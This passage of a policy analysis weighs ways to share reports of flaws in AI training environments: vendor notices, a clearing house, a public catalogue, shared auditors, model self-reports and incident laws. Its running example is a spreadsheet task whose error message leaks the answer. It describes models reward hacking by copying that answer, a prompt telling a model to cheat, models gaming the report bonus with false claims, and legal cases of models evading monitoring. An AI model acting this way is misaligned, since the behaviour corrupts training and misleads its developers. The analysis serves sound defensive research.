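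### A vendor's duty to tell every customer

An environment vendor could agree in its sales contracts to notify every buyer of an environment when it finds a flaw, just as a car maker that finds faulty brakes in a model writes to all registered owners, not only the one who complained. There appears to be no published proposal for this in the environment market, so the design below is modeled on product recalls.

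The contract would require the vendor to confirm or reject a reported flaw within, say, two working days. If the vendor confirms the flaw, it would have to immediately tell every customer with an affected version which tasks to stop using, and send the repair and a test later. Every customer would agree in advance to let the vendor forward its defect reports without naming the customer, so the vendor wouldn't have to wait for permission to share them.

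In the spreadsheet case, the finder reports the leak on a Monday, and by Wednesday the vendor has told the two other buyers to stop training on the office tasks. The vendor doesn't tell those buyers who sent the report or tell the finder anything about them. Each buyer can later check the repair by entering wrong numbers in its own copy.

The weak point is that the vendor has to report its own flaws. In the earlier example, disclosing a flaw carried a 5% risk of losing the customer and being caught hiding one carried a 30% risk, so hiding it was better for the vendor if the chance of discovery was below 17%. A contractual penalty would lower that threshold. Suppose losing a customer costs the vendor a year's fees, and a customer that discovers concealment can also claim a refund of 70% of a year's fees. Discovery then costs the vendor an average of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 year's fees, while disclosure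 costs an average of 0.05, so hiding the flaw is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is below 5%.

Buyers would be more likely to discover defects a vendor failed to report if they asked an outside auditor to compare the vendor's defect log with the notices it sent. The auditor would not have to reveal the customers' names. Most small vendors could not afford the audit on their own, but buyers who spend six or seven figures per quarter could share the cost.

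If the vendor sells its spreadsheet program to another environment company, the contract must require that company to pass notices to its own buyers. Contracts don't help if the vendor has closed or if a competitor has made the same mistake in separate code.

### A clearing house that removes the finder's name

A neutral body could help share reports of flaws when no single vendor can reach everyone affected. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the industry. The idea of a similar clearing house for environment flaws is an analogy from aviation, but the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre, Appel and others proposed for flaws in AI systems would do much the same work. Their proposal leaves open how to find the buyers of an environment when its sales are secret.

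One possible solution uses file fingerprints, which are short strings of characters that a standard program can compute from any file. Identical files always produce the same string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Each developer would send the clearing house the fingerprints of the files in its environments, along with a contact address. The finder of the spreadsheet leak would submit its report with the fingerprint of the file that writes the error messages. The clearing house would forward the report to any other developer that had sent the same fingerprint.

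Fingerprinting each file separately lets the clearing house find a company that has the faulty file inside a different product. But changing a single character in the file changes its fingerprint, so the search would miss a customised copy. Secrecy is also limited, because anyone who holds both the vendor's product and the clearing house's records could work out who else bought it. Developers would have to trust the clearing house either to protect its records or to have software do the matching without showing the records to staff.

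Removing the finder's name only partly hides its identity, because so few developers buy each product. If a product has three buyers and one receives a warning, it can guess that the report probably came from one of the other two. The clearing house could make guessing harder by also accepting reports from vendors and outside researchers, since the sender might then not be a buyer. Holding reports and sending several together would also protect the finder, but the other buyers would keep training on the flawed environment in the meantime.

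Anonymity also makes it easier to send false reports. A developer could report a nonexistent flaw in a good environment so that its rivals stop using it. The clearing house should therefore know who sent each report, even though the recipients do not, and should reproduce the flaw before forwarding the report. It would need a copy of the environment, which the vendor could provide under a confidentiality agreement. Confirming the spreadsheet leak would then take a few minutes. If a vendor refused to provide a copy, the clearing house could still forward the report, marked as unconfirmed.

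The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026, could run such a service. It would operate without government oversight, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

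None of the reported plans mentions environment flaws. The new body might also leave out many of the developers that need warnings. Its founders did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of The Information's report. Some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to competitors. A clearing house for flaws would have to admit any developer that owns the affected environments, including those the founders regard as rivals or too small to assess.

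### A public catalogue of mistakes

A catalogue would describe kinds of flaw without naming private products or publishing working exploits for them. Software security has long had such a catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of programming mistake separately from the individual flaws in the CVE catalogue.

The closest thing to a shared catalogue of flaws in training environments is an appendix by Zarov and colleagues. It groups their findings by mechanism, not by environment, names some openly published collections, and describes how the flaws in them work. Wang and colleagues' checklist of 30 questions is another start. Neither is a permanent catalogue that several companies add to.

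An entry for the spreadsheet leak might read: "Error messages can contain the stored answer. To test for this, submit a wrong answer to each task and search everything the environment returns for the right one." A developer could run this test automatically on thousands of tasks from different vendors. It would find the same mistake in products that share no code with the spreadsheet, which neither a vendor's notice nor a fingerprint search could do. A reader could not tell from the entry who found the flaw or which products have it.

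However, the two other buyers learn that they are affected only if they run the test properly. For example, if the stored total is 4,812,377 and the message displays "4.8 million", a search for the exact number finds nothing. Suppose 40% of developers run a new test within a month and it detects the leak 80% of the time. Each of the two buyers then has a 32% chance of finding the leak within that month, compared with nearly 100% if the vendor writes to both.

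A catalogue needs an editor to merge duplicate entries and remove tests that do not work. False entries are less dangerous in a catalogue than in a clearing house, because nobody has to stop using an environment until a test has found a flaw in it. The editor could publish a deliberately faulty sample environment with each entry, so readers can check whether their version of the test catches the flaw.

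### Auditors who work inside several developers

In November 2026, CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, published the most concrete proposal for sharing auditors. Their team would work inside several Chinese developers, alongside each company's own safety staff, to find and fix broken environments from domestic vendors. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on improving capabilities, and many people at these companies think they would lose too much by slowing development. An outside team would therefore supply people for work that the companies are reluctant to staff themselves.

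The team plans both to embed auditors and to publish reports each season, and sometimes on individual cases, about the kinds of reward hacking it sees. The reports would include practical advice for vendors and other researchers. CMLKevin and Sun say they are in good standing with several developers, whose employees often take their courses, and that some are directly interested. But the project has not yet reported any audits, and they describe their team as young.

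An embedded audit team that works for two buyers of the spreadsheet would know that both have the leak, which nobody else in the market except the vendor can see. The team could test the product inside each company's harness, search the saved attempts for copied answers and check the repair. The finder wouldn't have to write a report for outsiders.

The auditors' contracts determine whether they may use what they know. CMLKevin and Sun do not explain what an auditor who finds a flaw at one company could tell another. A workable rule would let auditors describe a flaw to any client that already has the same environment, but forbid them to reveal which other clients have it. The vendor would also have to agree. Without such a rule, a conscientious auditor could not warn a second client that it was training on a flaw the auditor had already fixed for the first.

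An auditing team can warn only its clients. Suppose one of ten developers finds a flaw in an environment that two of the others also bought, and the team works for the finder and three of the other nine. The chance that both other buyers are among those three is (3 × 2)/(9 × 8), or 8%, and the chance that at least one is among them is 58%. A team with more clients could warn more buyers, but its mistakes would also affect more companies. If it has no test for some kind of leak, all its clients may miss that leak. It is also awkward for auditors to publish findings that embarrass their clients, because the clients pay for the work or provide the access.

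American developers may soon have more outside auditors as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could tell others about environment flaws only if their work included training environments and their contracts allowed it.

### Reports written by the models themselves

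All these channels depend on someone noticing a flaw. The model is often best placed to notice, because it makes far more attempts than human reviewers could read. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* includes a prompt that tells a model in training to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the developers understand their environments. Like inoculation prompting, this gives the model permission to cheat, but it produces cheating attempts rather than reports, so someone still has to find the cheating and work out what caused it.

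*Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes giving the model a tool during training for reporting that a task is open to cheating. If the developer accepts the report, the model would receive more reward than for passing the task, perhaps 110% of the full score, so that reporting an exploit earns more than using it. Nobody has tested this yet, and an outside team would struggle to do so without help from a leading developer.

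To prove its claim, the model must explain how the exploit works and make two submissions that both look as if they should fail. The only difference is that one uses the exploit and passes. For the spreadsheet, the model could enter a wrong number and stop in the first submission, which fails. In the second, it could enter a wrong number and then copy the figure from the message, which passes. The judges would need to see the model's actions as well as the final cell, because the copied figure is correct and looks like honest work.

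Several language models would examine each report, and a person would quickly confirm any they accept. The developer would then fix or withdraw the environment and check others for the same mistake. It might also search old attempts for the exploit and return to an earlier copy of the model if too many had used it. The developer could send the report to the vendor or a clearing house, along with the two submissions for testing the fix.

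The bonus is weaker in training than it looks. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts at the revenue task, 14 fail, one copies the answer for a score of 1, and one reports the leak for 1.1. Under GRPO, the report gets an advantage of +2.79 and the copying attempt gets +2.50, so training reinforces both behaviours almost equally at first. The extra 0.1 makes a clear difference only when few failures remain. In a group with eight reports and eight copying attempts, each report gets +1 and each copying attempt gets −1. A developer could improve this by setting the score of any attempt that used the reported exploit to 0 before updating the model. In the first group, the report would then get +3.87 and the copying attempt −0.26.

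False reports are the most obvious danger. Under the proposal, a model whose report fails usually gets another try at the task without the option to report. Let p be its chance of passing the task and q the chance that the judges wrongly accept a false report. A false report followed by a second try is worth

1.1q + (1 − q)p

on average, which is more than p whenever q is above zero. For a hard task with p = 5% and q = 10%, it is worth 0.155, about three times as much as an honest attempt. The proposal therefore includes penalties for models that file too many false reports. If a rejected report instead cost 0.5 and ended the attempt, a false report on the same task would pay only if the judges accepted more than 34% of them. But a penalty that large might also discourage the model from reporting real flaws that are hard to prove.

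The developer would mix in some very difficult tasks that it strongly believes are secure, so that a flaw report on one of them suggests the model is making things up. Other tasks would contain a known flaw, and the model would receive the usual bonus for reporting it or a severe penalty for using it without reporting it. Both kinds of trap work only if the model can't tell them from ordinary tasks.

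The number of reports could also be a problem. If a model attempts each of 300 office tasks 64 times and reports the leak in 1% of those 19,200 attempts, the developer receives 192 reports about one forgotten debugging aid. Software can group reports that point to the same file and, using little compute, filter them by giving each report's instructions to a weaker model and checking whether its scores rise. A flaw in a language-model grader is harder to confirm, because the judges may disagree about whether the work deserved its score.

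Training a model to look for exploits may also make it better at finding them, according to the proposal itself, and that skill would help a dishonest user of the finished model. A small experiment on environments with known flaws is therefore a sensible start, and it should measure whether the model still reports the flaws after the bonus is removed.

### Whether the law already requires a report

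California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four things:

1. someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
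4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The spreadsheet leak falls far short of all these definitions, because the model has permission to enter numbers and deceives and harms nobody.

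Cheating in training could plausibly meet the definition without hurting anyone only through the part about deception. For example, a developer must report that a model learned to disable its monitoring software and hid what it had done, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to name the environment where the model learned the behavior, or the environment's vendor.

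The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a much shorter deadline, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the urgent case | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
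| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same urgent case | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable public authority in the urgent case | An anonymised annual summary from 2028, with other information the office considers relevant |

Both laws exempt the reports from public-records requests and bar the annual summaries from revealing trade secrets. The states may pass reports to other government bodies, but neither law provides for warning other developers. New York's office could include a general lesson about training environments in its annual summary, but a lesson published a year late would not help anyone training on the spreadsheet now.

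Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Freshfields explains that this duty is separate from the Article 73 rules for high-risk AI systems. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a leaking training task has none of these results. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

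A flaw might still appear in a European incident report after something has gone wrong, though others training on the same environment would have needed the warning much earlier. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to keep track of information that could point to a coming incident, because such records are scattered and easily lost. A developer that kept a good log of environment flaws could check whether one of them had taught a model the behaviour behind an accident.

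Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but a duty to report every flaw would overwhelm regulators, since one training run alone led to 305 fixes. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early signs of trouble better than mandatory reporting. The Forum has an interest in lighter regulation, but its argument is sound for the spreadsheet leak, because a state emergency office could do little with a report of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) argues that California should ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which is a different aim from sharing information about flaws. Governments could instead require developers to log serious environment flaws and notify the vendor, without sending each report to the state.

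### The spreadsheet leak in each channel

| Channel | Origin of the design | Who hears about the leak | What recipients learn about the finder | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | In use for other kinds of flaw | Other members, whether or not they own the product | Probably that it owns the product | Each recipient |
| Vendor's notice | Construction from product recalls | Both other buyers | Nothing directly | The vendor, then each buyer |
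| Clearing house | Construction from aviation, with a similar proposal for AI systems | Buyers that have registered a matching file | Nothing directly, but there are few candidates | The clearing house, if it has a copy |
| Public catalogue | Existing lists by researchers, and a proposal for regular reports | Anyone who reads it, though not as a warning about this product | Nothing | Each reader |
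| Shared auditors | Published proposal for China | Buyers that use the same auditors | Nothing, if the contracts forbid it | The auditors |
| Legal duty to report incidents | Law in California, New York and the EU | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |

A notice from the vendor works best in the spreadsheet case because the vendor knows both buyers and controls the code. It would work much less well for a flaw that several vendors had introduced independently, for which a catalogue is the natural choice.

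Good warnings can create a new problem, because each buyer may leave the auditing to the others. Suppose a careful audit always finds the leak and costs a fraction r of what finding it would save each buyer. All n buyers decide separately whether to audit, and a buyer that does not audit still receives the warning if anyone else does. If every buyer is equally likely to audit, each will be indifferent when the chance that none of the others audits equals r. The chance that nobody audits at all is then

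r^(n/(n − 1))

With three buyers and an audit that costs half of what it saves, the chance that nobody audits is 0.5^1.5, or 35%. If the audit costs a tenth of what it saves, that chance falls to about 3%. A lone buyer would always audit in either case, since the audit saves more than it costs.

Vendors and developers can therefore reduce free riding by subsidizing audits. A vendor could pay a reward for each confirmed flaw. In the example, a payment that covers 80% of the audit's cost lowers r from 0.5 to 0.1. The clearing house could also charge all its members a fee to fund such payments, which would work even though members can't see who sends the reports. Expelling members for not reporting would be harder to do fairly, because some of them will have found no flaws.

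Each channel needs different precautions against false reports. The vendor can test a claim at once but may be tempted to reject a true one, so the finder should be able to appeal to someone else. Forum members know who sent them a report and can stop trusting a careless colleague. Auditors can reproduce a flaw before they mention it. In every case, the most useful protection is a test that anyone with the environment can run, such as entering a wrong number and reading the resulting message.

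A new clearing house would also have to justify its cost. In the earlier estimate, warning the two other buyers about a leak in 300 tasks saved about $576,000 in computing on average, and warning them about a leak in one task saved about $1,900. If a clearing house had a budget of $1 million a year (an invented figure), two reports of the larger kind would cover it, but it would take more than 500 of the smaller kind. A vendor can email the same warnings to its own customers at almost no cost. A clearing house should therefore concentrate on broad flaws that no single vendor can deal with, such as a defect in a component that several vendors use or in a product whose vendor has closed.
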